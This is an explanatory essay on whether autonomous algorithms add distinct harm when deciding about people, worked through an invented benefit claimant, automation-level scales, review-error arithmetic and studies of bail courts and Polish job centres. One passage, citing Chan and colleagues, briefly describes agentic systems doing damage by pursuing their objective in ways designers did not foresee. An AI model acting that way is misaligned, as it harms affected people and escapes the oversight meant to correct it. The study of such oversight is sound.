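# Whether increasingly autonomous algorithms pose a distinct danger when they hold power over individuals

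## From a score to a decision: the background

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed procedure to make, or help make, decisions about people. Benefit agencies use it to check claims, banks to grade borrowers, American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and employers to sift applications. The procedure may produce an advisory score, which is a number or category given to a person who then decides, or an automated decision, which is an outcome that takes effect without another person weighing the case. A system's autonomy is the degree to which its outputs take effect without human mediation.

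People disagree about what autonomy adds to the risk. Some think removing the person from the decision is a danger in itself. Others think it enlarges dangers that a poor model or a harsh rule has already created. A third group locates the harm in the model, the rule and the data, and thinks the argument about autonomy draws attention away from them. Comparing these views requires a case in which the person's role varies and as little else as possible changes.

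### One claim, four arrangements

Anna Pell, an invented applicant, is fifty-four and packed boxes in a warehouse until a spinal condition stopped her. She claims a disability benefit of £600 a month. The agency uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a claim is to fail the eligibility test, and the model computes a score of 71 out of 100 from her form and work history. Her file also contains a letter from a hospital consultant, who writes that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, but the model has no field for the letter.

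Suppose first that a caseworker opens the file and sees the score of 71. The score doesn't determine what to do, so the caseworker has to decide how much weight to give the letter against it and how high a risk justifies a refusal. Two caseworkers in the same office may decide both differently.

The screen could instead show a recommendation, an output that names the action to take, such as "refuse". Managers have decided that claims scoring above a threshold of 60 should fail, and their choice reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. If wrongly refusing someone does harm *R*, wrongly paying someone does harm *W*, and *p* is the probability that the claim is ineligible, then refusing has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *W*). Setting the threshold at 0.6 means treating a wrongful refusal as one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment. A caseworker who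 thought it three times as bad would set the threshold at 0.75 and, going by the score alone, would pay Pell. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist that prediction, recommendation, decision and execution are four different things. The threshold turns a prediction into a recommendation, but the caseworker can still grant the claim, and no letter goes to Pell until she signs one.

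Under a default refusal, the refusal is already in the record when the caseworker opens the file. She can accept it by pressing one key, but to reject it she must write reasons for a supervisor to read. She has the same authority as before, but an override (when a reviewer replaces the algorithm's result with a different one) now takes her perhaps half an hour, on a day with forty files. Much also depends on what happens if she does nothing. The agency could build the system to hold the refusal until she presses the key, or to send the refusal letter on Friday unless she has entered her reasons.

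In the final case, the caseworker plays no part. The software applies the threshold, writes the refusal and sends it that night. If Pell appeals, someone may read the file, but the refusal will already have taken effect.

The score of 71, the eligibility rule and the £600 are the same in every version. The agency remains the deploying body, the organisation that uses the algorithm and answers for it in law. If the model is biased against people with patchy work histories, it is biased in every version. Moving from a bare score to a recommendation adds the managers' threshold, so the cleanest comparison is between the recommended refusal and the automated one, where only the caseworker's part changes. The term *distinct danger* refers to the harm that autonomy adds in that comparison, when the model, the rule, the data and the stakes stay fixed. Autonomy could also reduce harm, because although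 a caseworker who reads the consultant's letter may save a good claim from refusal, a tired or hostile one may refuse a claim that the software would have paid.

Some government agencies use advisory tools such as Avola, which helps caseworkers assess eligibility for benefits. Its entry in an algorithm register, a public list of the software that government bodies use, states that Avola makes no decisions automatically and that the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may see the tool as the law itself in executable form, free of the data problems that affect statistical models. They may then follow its output instead of checking the case themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. The study maps how this could lead to a wrongful refusal of benefits, but gives no figure for how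 often it happens.

### Stages and degrees of automation

Engineers and psychologists had terms for these differences well before the current systems existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may gather and analyse information by itself while a person does all the choosing. In Pell's case, the software always gathers the form and the work history and computes the score. The arrangements differ in the later stages.

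| Arrangement | Choosing | Acting | If the caseworker does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory score | Caseworker | Caseworker | The claim waits |
| Recommended refusal | Software suggests, caseworker chooses | Caseworker | The claim waits |
| Default refusal, keystroke version | Software chooses, caseworker confirms or gives reasons | Software, after the keystroke | The claim waits |
| Default refusal, Friday version | Software chooses, caseworker can veto with reasons | Software, on Friday | The refusal goes out |
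| Automated refusal | Software | Software | No caseworker has the file, and the refusal goes out |

Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and the consultant's letter is a small example. A caseworker who makes the choice also gathers and analyses some information herself, because she reads the file. If the choice is automated, she no longer reads the file, and the letter drops out of the process even though nobody meant to change how information is gathered.

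The three authors set out a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The recommended refusal is at level 4, the keystroke version of the default refusal is at level 5, and the Friday version is at level 6. The automated refusal is at level 7 or higher, depending on whether anyone in the agency is told about it.

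Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a break in kind, although it looks like any other step on this scale. At level 5 the person is a "gate", because no output takes effect without her. At level 6 she is a "switch", able to redirect a process that runs by default without her. The test is what would happen in her absence. Suppose the caseworker falls ill on Thursday. In the keystroke version, Pell's claim sits in a queue. In the Friday version, Pell gets a refusal that no person has looked at, which makes it an automated decision even though the agency's procedures provide for a reviewer.

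One can accept the break and still doubt how much protection a gate gives. A caseworker who approves every refusal within four seconds is a gate by this definition, because Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off, however routine. They think effective oversight usually requires a person in the right causal position, but that this is never enough, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. Review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the result is called *meaningful human involvement*.

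### Where the agency puts its reviewers

Suppose the agency handles 10,000 claims a month. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each claim before the decision, the work takes 5,000 hours a month, and managers will feel some pressure to shorten the reviews. The agency could instead hold each day's refusals until a supervisor has reviewed them as a batch. On Baum and Laux's account, this has the same causal standing as reviewing each claim separately, because someone can still step in before the particular outcome takes effect.

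The order of work also matters. A caseworker who reads the consultant's letter and forms a view before opening the score contributes a second judgement. If she sees the score of 71 first, it may influence how she reads the letter. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension, because two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they reach their judgement independently of the system or through it, and much of the value of a check depends on that difference.

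Reviewing only the exceptions takes less staff time, because the software decides the ordinary claims and passes the rest to a caseworker. Suppose the agency counts a score between 55 and 65 as an exception, and 800 claims fall in that band. Review time falls to 400 hours. A caseworker decides those 800 claims, and the software decides the other 9,200, including Pell's, which scored 71. The hospital letter makes her claim unusual, but it doesn't affect the sorting, which is based on the score. The agency could instead define an exception as any file with a hospital letter, or any refusal that the applicant disputes, though a reviewer would see a disputed refusal only after it had taken effect.

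An agency can also review only totals. An analyst looks at the monthly refusal rates and adjusts the threshold or has the model retrained. Baum and Laux point out that this kind of periodic inspection corrects later decisions but not the ones inspected. If the analyst finds in April that the software refused too many people with spinal conditions in March, May's applicants may benefit, but Pell's refusal stands unless she appeals or the agency reopens it. Still, an analyst can see from the totals that the software refuses spinal claims at twice the rate of comparable ones, which a caseworker with one claim in front of her cannot.

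Besides reacting to a system's outputs in these ways, people can limit in advance what it may do. The agency might let the software grant claims but never refuse them. A score of 71 would then always send Pell's file to a caseworker.

### Power over an individual

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that a spam filter also decides alone. Hardly anyone wants a caseworker to review its decisions. The benefit software differs in the power behind its outputs. Power over an individual is the ability to change someone's options, income, liberty or standing without their consent. A lender has this power over a borrower's options, and a court has it over a defendant's liberty. An agency that puts a fraud marker on a person's record has it over their standing with every official who later reads that record.

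The definition is about the ability to change things, so it covers refusals that leave everything as it was. Pell's income is the same after the refusal as before, but the agency could have raised it and she could not. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) reaches a parallel conclusion about which decisions "significantly" affect a person in European data protection law. If an employer runs psychometric tests and then hires none of the applicants, the decision may affect them significantly even though it doesn't change their position. Applying for something also doesn't amount to consenting to whatever answer comes back, and Pell could not have applied elsewhere because no other agency pays the benefit.

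The agency legally holds the power in all four arrangements. The software holds it in practice when its output is enough to exercise it, as with the automated refusal. An advisory score is not enough, even if it strongly influences the caseworker, because the caseworker's signature is what exercises the power.

### Autonomy is not intelligence

Nothing so far requires clever software. Suppose the benefit has a savings limit, and the agency's computer refuses everyone who declares more than £16,000. The rule takes one line of code, and a clerk could check it by eye. If nobody reads the refusals before they go out, the system is fully autonomous. Now suppose a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, goes through Pell's whole file, finds the consultant's letter and two relevant tribunal rulings, and drafts a careful four-page memo for the caseworker. This system is purely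 advisory, though it can do far more than the savings rule.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same separation for agents, AI systems that receive a goal and then choose and carry out the steps themselves. They treat autonomy as a design decision. They illustrate this with five versions of one agent that share the same model, tools, computer and request, and differ only in whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which grows with the range of tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may stop to ask for feedback. Their scale measures independence from the user, the person or organisation that issues the request. In the benefit case, the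 user is the benefits agency or its caseworker. Pell is the affected person, the individual the decision is about, and none of the five levels gives her a role.

Evaluators often treat the two properties as one. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are tests of how well a system performs. A good result on such a test is evidence of what a system could do alone, but little evidence of what anyone lets it do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a separate scale for each, in which the capability rating informs the permitted level of autonomy but does not determine it. The two are related in practice, since an agency will probably hand more kinds of claim to a system that can handle more kinds. But a system that applies a savings limit needs almost no capability to run alone, and a deploying body may automate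 a decision simply because doing so is cheap.

### An old worry

French legislators addressed the problem in the data protection law of January 1978. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), places tighter limits on judges than on officials. A court decision that involved assessing human conduct could not rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision of the same kind could use such processing, but not as its *sole* basis. A judge therefore could not rely even on an advisory score of this type, while a benefits caseworker could if something else also supported the decision. Another article gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The restrictions on decisions applied to profiles, so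 a simple savings limit would seem to fall outside them, however autonomously it ran.

Bygrave traces Article 15 of the 1995 European data protection directive, the forerunner of Article 22 of today's General Data Protection Regulation, to these French provisions. He also quotes the European Commission, which feared when it proposed an early version of the rule in 1990 that people would lose the capacity to influence powerful institutions that made decisions based solely on their "data shadow", the image of them in the files. In a separate statement, the Commission warned that a human decision-maker might give a computed result too much weight because it looked objective, and so abdicate responsibility. Pell could raise the first concern if the software refused her by itself, but the second arises only if a caseworker is still involved in the decision.

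## What it would mean for autonomy to be a danger of its own

Suppose the benefits agency runs two offices. In the first, the software recommends refusals and a caseworker decides. In the second, the software sends the refusals itself. Both offices use the same model, threshold and data, and every claim is worth £600 a month. Autonomy's contribution to harm is the second office's total harm over a year minus the first's. It is negative if the office with caseworkers caused more harm.

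### Keeping the pair matched

The caseworkers in the advisory office have to see the software's recommendation. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of adding the software with the effect of removing the person.

Holding the model fixed is harder than it looks. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) assume that a system fails equally often whether or not anyone checks it, but they also give reasons to doubt this. Developers may test more carefully when nobody will look at the output. They may also test less carefully, and Srivastava and Sah think this possible at Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

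Automation can also change how many decisions the agency makes. Once a refusal costs almost nothing, the agency might recheck every existing claimant monthly instead of every three years. The matched pair excludes this effect, because the two offices handle the same claims. What agencies will do once they can automate is a wider question, and the danger there could be greater.

### When review helps

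A refusal is wrong if the applicant meets the eligibility rule. Among the claims that the software would refuse, let *e* be the share whose refusal would be wrong. Reviewers overturn a share *c* of the wrong refusals and a share *m* of the right ones. A wrongful refusal does harm *D* and a wrongful grant does harm *G* (the *R* and *W* behind the managers' threshold).

In the automated office every refusal stands, so the average harm per claim is *e*·*D*. In the advisory office, the wrongful refusals that reviewers miss do harm *e*·(1 − *c*)·*D*, and the sound refusals that they overturn do harm (1 − *e*)·*m*·*G*. Subtracting the second office from the first gives autonomy's contribution per claim:

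*e*·*c*·*D* − (1 − *e*)·*m*·*G*

So review reduces harm, and removing it adds harm, when *e*·*c*·*D* exceeds (1 − *e*)·*m*·*G*.

Suppose the software recommends 100,000 refusals and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers overturn 40% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. They correct 2,000 of the 5,000 wrongful refusals, but they also grant 2,850 of the 95,000 claims that should have failed, so total errors rise from 5,000 to 5,850. Total harm still falls if the harm of a wrongful refusal, *D*, is more than 1.425 times the harm of a wrongful grant, *G*. An auditor who only counted mistakes would conclude that the reviewers were making things worse even in that case.

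The managers treat *D* as 1.5 times *G*, so by their own standard review is only just worth having. The gain from review equals the harm of 150 wrongful grants, and the work takes 50,000 hours at half an hour a file. If *D* is three times *G*, the gain from the same reviews equals the harm of 3,150 wrongful grants.

The answer also flips with the quality of the reviewing. Each row below starts from the same 100,000 refusals, with 5,000 errors before review.

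| Wrong refusals overturned (*c*) | Right refusals overturned (*m*) | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful grants created | Total errors | Review reduces harm if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 2,000 | 2,850 | 5,850 | 1.425 *G* |
| 60% | 3% | 3,000 | 2,850 | 4,850 | 0.95 *G* |
| 40% | 1% | 2,000 | 950 | 3,950 | 0.475 *G* |
| 10% | 0.5% | 500 | 475 | 4,975 | 0.95 *G* |
| 10% | 3% | 500 | 2,850 | 7,350 | 5.7 *G* |
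| 5% | 5% | 250 | 4,750 | 9,500 | 19 *G* |

The reviewers in the last row do no better than if they picked files at random. Those in the fourth row, who overturn 10% and 0.5%, uphold nearly every decision, and their office makes almost as many errors as the automated one. A small difference between the two offices can therefore mean either that the software needs little checking or that nobody is really checking it. At the managers' cost ratio, the fourth-row reviewers do slightly more good than the busier reviewers in the first row, because they overturn so few sound refusals. At a ratio of three to one, the busier reviewers do much more good.

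Review improves on the model only if reviewers are good enough at telling wrong refusals from right ones. Rearranged, the condition is that *c*/*m* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e* multiplied by *G*/*D*. If the two errors are equally bad and 5% of refusals are wrong, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. The threshold falls to 4 times if 20% of refusals are wrong and rises to 99 times if 1% are, so a more accurate model is harder for reviewers to improve on.

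That is an average over all the files, but Pell's is not typical. If her score of 71 is a fair estimate, refusing her has a 29% chance of being wrong. In cases like hers, reviewers who overturn 40% of wrong refusals and 3% of correct ones reduce the expected harm as long as *D* is more than about 0.18 times *G*. An agency with few reviewers would do better to send them the refusals near the threshold than a random sample.

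The condition can also be written in a form that needs only the overridden files. In the main example, reviewers overturn 4,850 refusals, and 2,000 of those refusals (41%) were wrong. Review helps when this share is above *G*/(*D* + *G*), which is 40% at the managers' ratio. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) derives a similar threshold for when software should recommend the opposite of a person's unaided choice. It should do so once the chance that the choice is mistaken reaches the loss from one kind of error divided by the sum of the losses from both kinds.

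Whether real reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones this well is an empirical question. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers one reason for hope. It found that staff screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline followed an algorithm's recommendation less often when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

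### A close approximation in the bail courts

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) come close to running the matched pair. They studied Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature or must first deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

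No court let the tool decide alone, and the researchers couldn't observe what people who received cash bail would have done without it, so they calculated the range of results that the data allow. The tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. Judges without the tool did less harm than the tool without judges if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Below those ratios, the data don't show which did less harm, and the tool alone was not shown to do less harm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The properly matched comparison, between the tool alone and judges who had seen its recommendation, gave broadly similar results, though they were ambiguous for some groups of defendants.

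So on most views of how bad needless bail is, autonomy would have added harm in Dane County, because the tool there was harsher than the judges. In Utah, the judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from a trial of the same assessment there. In 46.1% of the cases in which the judges saw the tool's advice, it recommended release and they set cash bail. Taking the judges out would have meant many more releases in Utah and fewer in Dane County. Whether that is a harm or a benefit again depends on how bad each kind of error is taken to be.

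Letting a tool make decisions may be very different from letting it advise. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly rely on their own judgment, handing the decision to the tool is a large change, but it is a small one in an office where caseworkers already accept whatever appears on the screen.

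Mistakes are harder to define in bail decisions than in the benefit example. The assessment predicts what a defendant will do if released. Imai and colleagues point out that this doesn't distinguish a person whom cash bail would deter from one who would reoffend either way, or from one whom it would make more likely to reoffend. A judge who frees a high-risk defendant may have made no mistake if bail would have changed nothing. Without an agreed standard like the eligibility rule, *e*, *c* and *m* depend on whose standard the researcher adopts.

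### What the average leaves out

The inequality multiplies the number of errors by a fixed harm per error, so it gives the same total whether 5,000 wrongful refusals are scattered across the population or all fall on everyone with a spinal condition. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the difference matters, because bias does less damage when people apply it inconsistently than when a machine applies it to everyone.

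It also doesn't account for how long a fault lasts. Suppose a change to the model in March causes it to refuse 100 sound claims a week. If caseworkers notice after three weeks, 300 people have lost out, but if the agency finds out only when the first appeals succeed, thirty weeks later, 3,000 have. A value of *c* from an ordinary month wouldn't reflect this difference, because caseworkers help here mainly by warning of errors in files they haven't seen yet.

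*D* isn't really fixed either. If Pell wins an appeal after nine months, the agency can pay her the missing £5,400, but it can't give her back a flat she lost in the meantime. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, similarly objects that people with a right to human review after an automated decision have to ask for it, that many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and that the harm continues while they wait. The same reviewer can therefore prevent much more harm before a refusal takes effect than after it.

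Finally, the 95,000 correct refusals count as harmless in the inequality, but an applicant who was correctly refused might still have a complaint about how the agency treated her.

### Three answers

Those who think autonomy is a danger of its own can point to the consultant's letter. The agency could add a field to the model for such letters, but the next unusual file will contain something else nobody planned for. A person reading the file can stop for a reason the designers never imagined, and a more accurate model doesn't replace that ability.

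In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) describe four characteristics that make a system more of an agent: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a person in between, it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and it plans over long periods. The second is the closest to autonomy. They distinguish the resulting harms from bugs, because a system can do damage by successfully pursuing its objective in a way its designers didn't foresee. But they say that a factory robot can be highly autonomous without being an agent. Their case is therefore much stronger for systems that combine all four than for benefit software that compares a score with 60.

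A sceptic can fairly reply that Pell's refusal is simply an error, already included in the inequality's *e*. Anyone who holds that autonomy is a danger of its own therefore has to show that some extra harm remains even when the model makes no errors that a reviewer could correct.

On the **amplifier** view, nothing remains. Autonomy matters because it lets existing faults through. Srivastava and Sah express this as a product:

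expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure becomes harm × severity of the harm

Automation changes the middle term, the probability that a failure gets through and causes harm. In their illustration, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, 3% involve a failure, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With little human review, 85% of failures get through and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With more review, 15% get through and the expected loss is $225,000. The percentages are invented, but because the terms are multiplied, the same degree of automation can be harmless in one agency and disastrous in another, depending on how often failures occur and how much harm each one does.

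The formula counts only harm that follows a failure of the system, so it leaves out the harm reviewers do when they spoil a sound decision. This sets *m* to zero, so more review can never increase the expected harm. If the lender's reviewers overturned 3% of the 970 sound decisions, they would create about 29 new errors a month. At around $36,000 each, those errors would cancel the whole saving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends human involvement where mistakes by AI agents could do serious harm, but warns that such involvement is often impractical and that human bias and error can add to the risk.

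On the **distraction** view, people should be asking whether the agency ought to use the tool at all. Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't do the job these policies give them, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably improve when given explanations. The promise of oversight also makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts blame from the agency's leaders to its front-line staff. One of his examples is the Austrian Public Employment Service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise, and answered critics by calling it a mere second opinion.

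The main example gives this some support. Reviewers spend 50,000 hours correcting 2,000 wrongful refusals, and they create 2,850 wrongful grants. If the agency instead improved the model's data enough to cut the share of wrongful refusals from 5% to 3%, it would also prevent 2,000 of them, without creating any wrongful grants by override. Green wants agencies to justify a tool publicly, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win democratic approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that software should decide alone.

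Chan and colleagues answer a similar objection, that describing machines as agents lets people escape responsibility. They note that employers can be liable for harm their employees do, and see no reason why a company couldn't be responsible for a system that acts on its behalf.

The three views lead to different expectations about a series of matched pairs.

| View | Difference between the two offices | As the model's errors approach zero | Best way to reduce harm |
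|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of its own | The automated office does more harm | Some of the difference remains | Keep someone who can stop the outcome |
| Amplifier | The automated office does more harm where errors are common, costly or slow to surface | The difference disappears | Make fewer errors, or let fewer take effect |
| Distraction | Small, and sometimes in the automated office's favour | Harm falls in both offices by similar amounts | Fix the model or the rule, or stop using the tool |

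Researchers would need several pairs with different error rates to distinguish the first two views, since under both, the automated office would do worse in any single pair. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrongful refusals and never overturn a sound one. On the amplifier view, the difference per 100,000 refusals would be proportional to the error rate: 2,000 *D* when 5% are wrong, 800 *D* when 2% are wrong and 200 *D* when 0.5% are wrong. If researchers instead found 2,300 *D*, 1,100 *D* and 500 *D*, the model's errors would not explain the remaining 300 *D* in each case.

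Evidence that risk rises with autonomy across different systems is weaker than this. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites an analysis by Mitchell and colleagues that found such a rise, but more autonomous systems may also differ in their models, objectives and stakes. The distraction view poses another problem because it is partly about politics. A large difference between the two offices would show that Green is wrong about what reviewers can do, but not that he is wrong about agencies using reviewers as cover.

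## How far advice already decides

Anna Pell's caseworker can pay her even if the software recommends refusal. But if the caseworker signs every refusal it recommends, Pell would get the same letter from a fully automated office, and that office would do no more harm than one where the software only advises. Some critics think many real offices work like this. In their view, advisory tools already decide in practice, so making them autonomous adds little harm.

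A high rate of agreement isn't enough to establish this. Reviewers also have to agree because of the output, since a caseworker who would have refused Pell anyway has made her own decision. And they must not affect the result in any other way, such as through what they type into the system beforehand.

### Poland's job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. People in the third profile, roughly a third of the unemployed, could apply for almost nothing. Staff could accept the computed profile or change it.

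Counsellors almost never changed the profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 labour ministry figure showing that staff altered 0.58% of profiles, although almost half of the counsellors had done so at least once. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, puts the early rate at just under 1 in 100.

A 0.58% change rate could by itself mean that the profiles were rarely wrong. Counsellors changed 58 of every 10,000 profiles. If 58 were wrong, they may have caught every mistake. If 500 were wrong, they caught at most 11.6% of them, and if 2,000 were wrong, at most 2.9%. Review can be useful even when it changes so few results. In the benefit example, reviewers overturned 10% of wrong refusals and 0.5% of right ones. They changed just under 1% of results but still reduced harm slightly at the managers' cost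 ratio.

But the Polish counsellors had little chance to find mistakes. In 2014 each had an average of 234 unemployed people to deal with, and by December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. A counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification, and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

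Automation bias may explain some of this. But in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. This suggests that many counsellors left profiles unchanged for reasons other than a high opinion of the tool. It doesn't rule out misplaced trust, since an office can find a profile useless and still think it accurate.

The counsellors also affected the result by entering 16 of the 24 answers, while the system filled in the other eight from existing records. One question asked what made it hard for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor told the researchers that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the missing address, and a lack of job-search skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. The unemployed person couldn't see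 the options or correct the choice. None of these judgements counted as an override, so 0.58% understates how much the counsellors influenced the profiles.

The effect of automation would therefore have depended on which step the ministry automated. If it had kept the interview and removed only the sign-off, at most 0.58% of profiles would have been different, assuming counsellors went on filling in the answers as before. If people had answered the questions themselves online, many more profiles might have changed, for better or worse.

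A national average also does not show how offices differed. AlgorithmWatch found that the computer made the final decision in many areas but was only one part of a broader assessment in others. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set the scope of the data the system used.

### A recommendation added in Kentucky

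A judge's agreement with a tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the decision, because a judge who is advised to release a low-risk defendant may have meant to do so anyway. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) avoids this problem by studying a policy change in Kentucky. Bail judges there could already see a prediction of how likely each defendant was to miss court or be rearrested before trial. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. In terms of Pell's case, Kentucky moved from an advisory score to a recommendation without changing the model.

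Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by 50% in the low and moderate groups. The rise was about 40% in a second comparison, which used only cases near the line between moderate and high risk and subtracted any gap that existed there before the policy.

These figures are upper limits, because the policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some of them may have ignored until then. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Decisions there implied that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal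 cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people with minor charges and no risk factors, which suggests the same conclusion because any judge could recognise them as low-risk without a tool.

The new recommendation changed judges' decisions even though it gave them no new information about risk. Albright attributes this to reduced liability for mistakes. When a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible and the judge takes the blame, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share that blame with whoever designed it. This makes release less risky for the judge, although the defendant poses the same risk as before.

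The results fit this account, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that some judges took the new policy as official guidance on how to weigh liberty against risk, and adjusted their decisions out of deference instead of self-protection.

Kentucky's policy only recommended leniency, so it can't show what a recommendation to be harsh would do. Albright cites two other studies that offer limited evidence on this. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used arithmetical mistakes in sentencing guidelines, and found that mistaken recommendations affected sentences whether they were too high or too low. Hausman (2024) found that releases by the US immigration authorities fell by half after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

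The Kentucky results are strong evidence that recommendations influence decisions, but much weaker evidence that they determine them. Suppose judges had been lenient in 40 of every 100 marginal cases before the policy (an invented figure). A rise of 30–40% would bring that to between 52 and 56, and judges would still be setting money bail against the advice in the other 44 to 48. Software that carried out the recommendations would have been lenient in those cases too. So even when a tool has a large effect on people's decisions, automating those decisions can have a large further effect.

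### The price of disagreeing

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a related pressure. In its model, a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against the recommendation. The added harm might come from an audit, public criticism, or the way people feel losses relative to a default.

Pell's case shows how this works. The managers' threshold of 60% is *R*/(*R* + *W*), where the harm of a wrongful refusal, *R*, is 1.5 times that of a wrongful payment, *W*. Now suppose that a wrongful payment made against a "refuse" recommendation also costs the caseworker a personal amount Δ. Her threshold becomes

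*R* / (*R* + *W* + Δ)

If Δ is as large as *W*, the threshold falls to 1.5/3.5, or about 43%.

Suppose the consultant's letter persuades her that Pell has a 50% chance of being ineligible, not the 71% shown on the screen. She should now pay by the managers' standard, but she refuses because of the extra cost. She has read the file and changed her mind about the facts, yet Pell gets the same refusal that the software would have sent. Training her to spot the software's mistakes wouldn't help, because she has already spotted this one.

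The pressure can also favour the applicant. If the software recommends payment, and she bears the same Δ for a wrongful refusal against that advice, her threshold for refusing becomes (*R* + Δ)/(*R* + *W* + Δ), or about 71%. She would pay one applicant and refuse another, even if she thought both were 55% likely to be ineligible, because the software recommended different decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that overriding advice carries extra personal risk and don't measure that risk, so their model can't show how often it leads reviewers to follow advice they doubt. The model does suggest that this happens when their doubts are too weak to justify the risk. If the letter had lowered the caseworker's estimate to 35%, she would have paid Pell despite the pressure. Full automation would also remove her from the cases where she is confident that the software is wrong, and those may be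 the ones where she does the most good.

In Albright's explanation, a mistake is less bad for the decision-maker if they followed the advice, while in this model it is worse if they departed from it. The effect on the decision is similar, but the remedies aren't quite the same. To address the first, an agency would hold caseworkers responsible for mistakes even when they followed the software's advice. To address the second, it would stop treating a mistaken override as worse than any other mistake.

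### What a bare score changes

A score alone seems to let the person making the decision weigh the harms. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* with 2,140 members of the American public recruited online. Participants made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements.

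Green and Chen tested separately whether a score changes a person's estimate of the risk and whether it changes how much that risk counts in the decision. They did this by relating each decision to the risk the participant perceived. If people who perceive the same risk decide differently when they have seen a score, the score has affected more than their estimates.

Participants who saw the score predicted risk more accurately, but they also weighed risk differently when making decisions. In the bail setting they became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans setting they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%.

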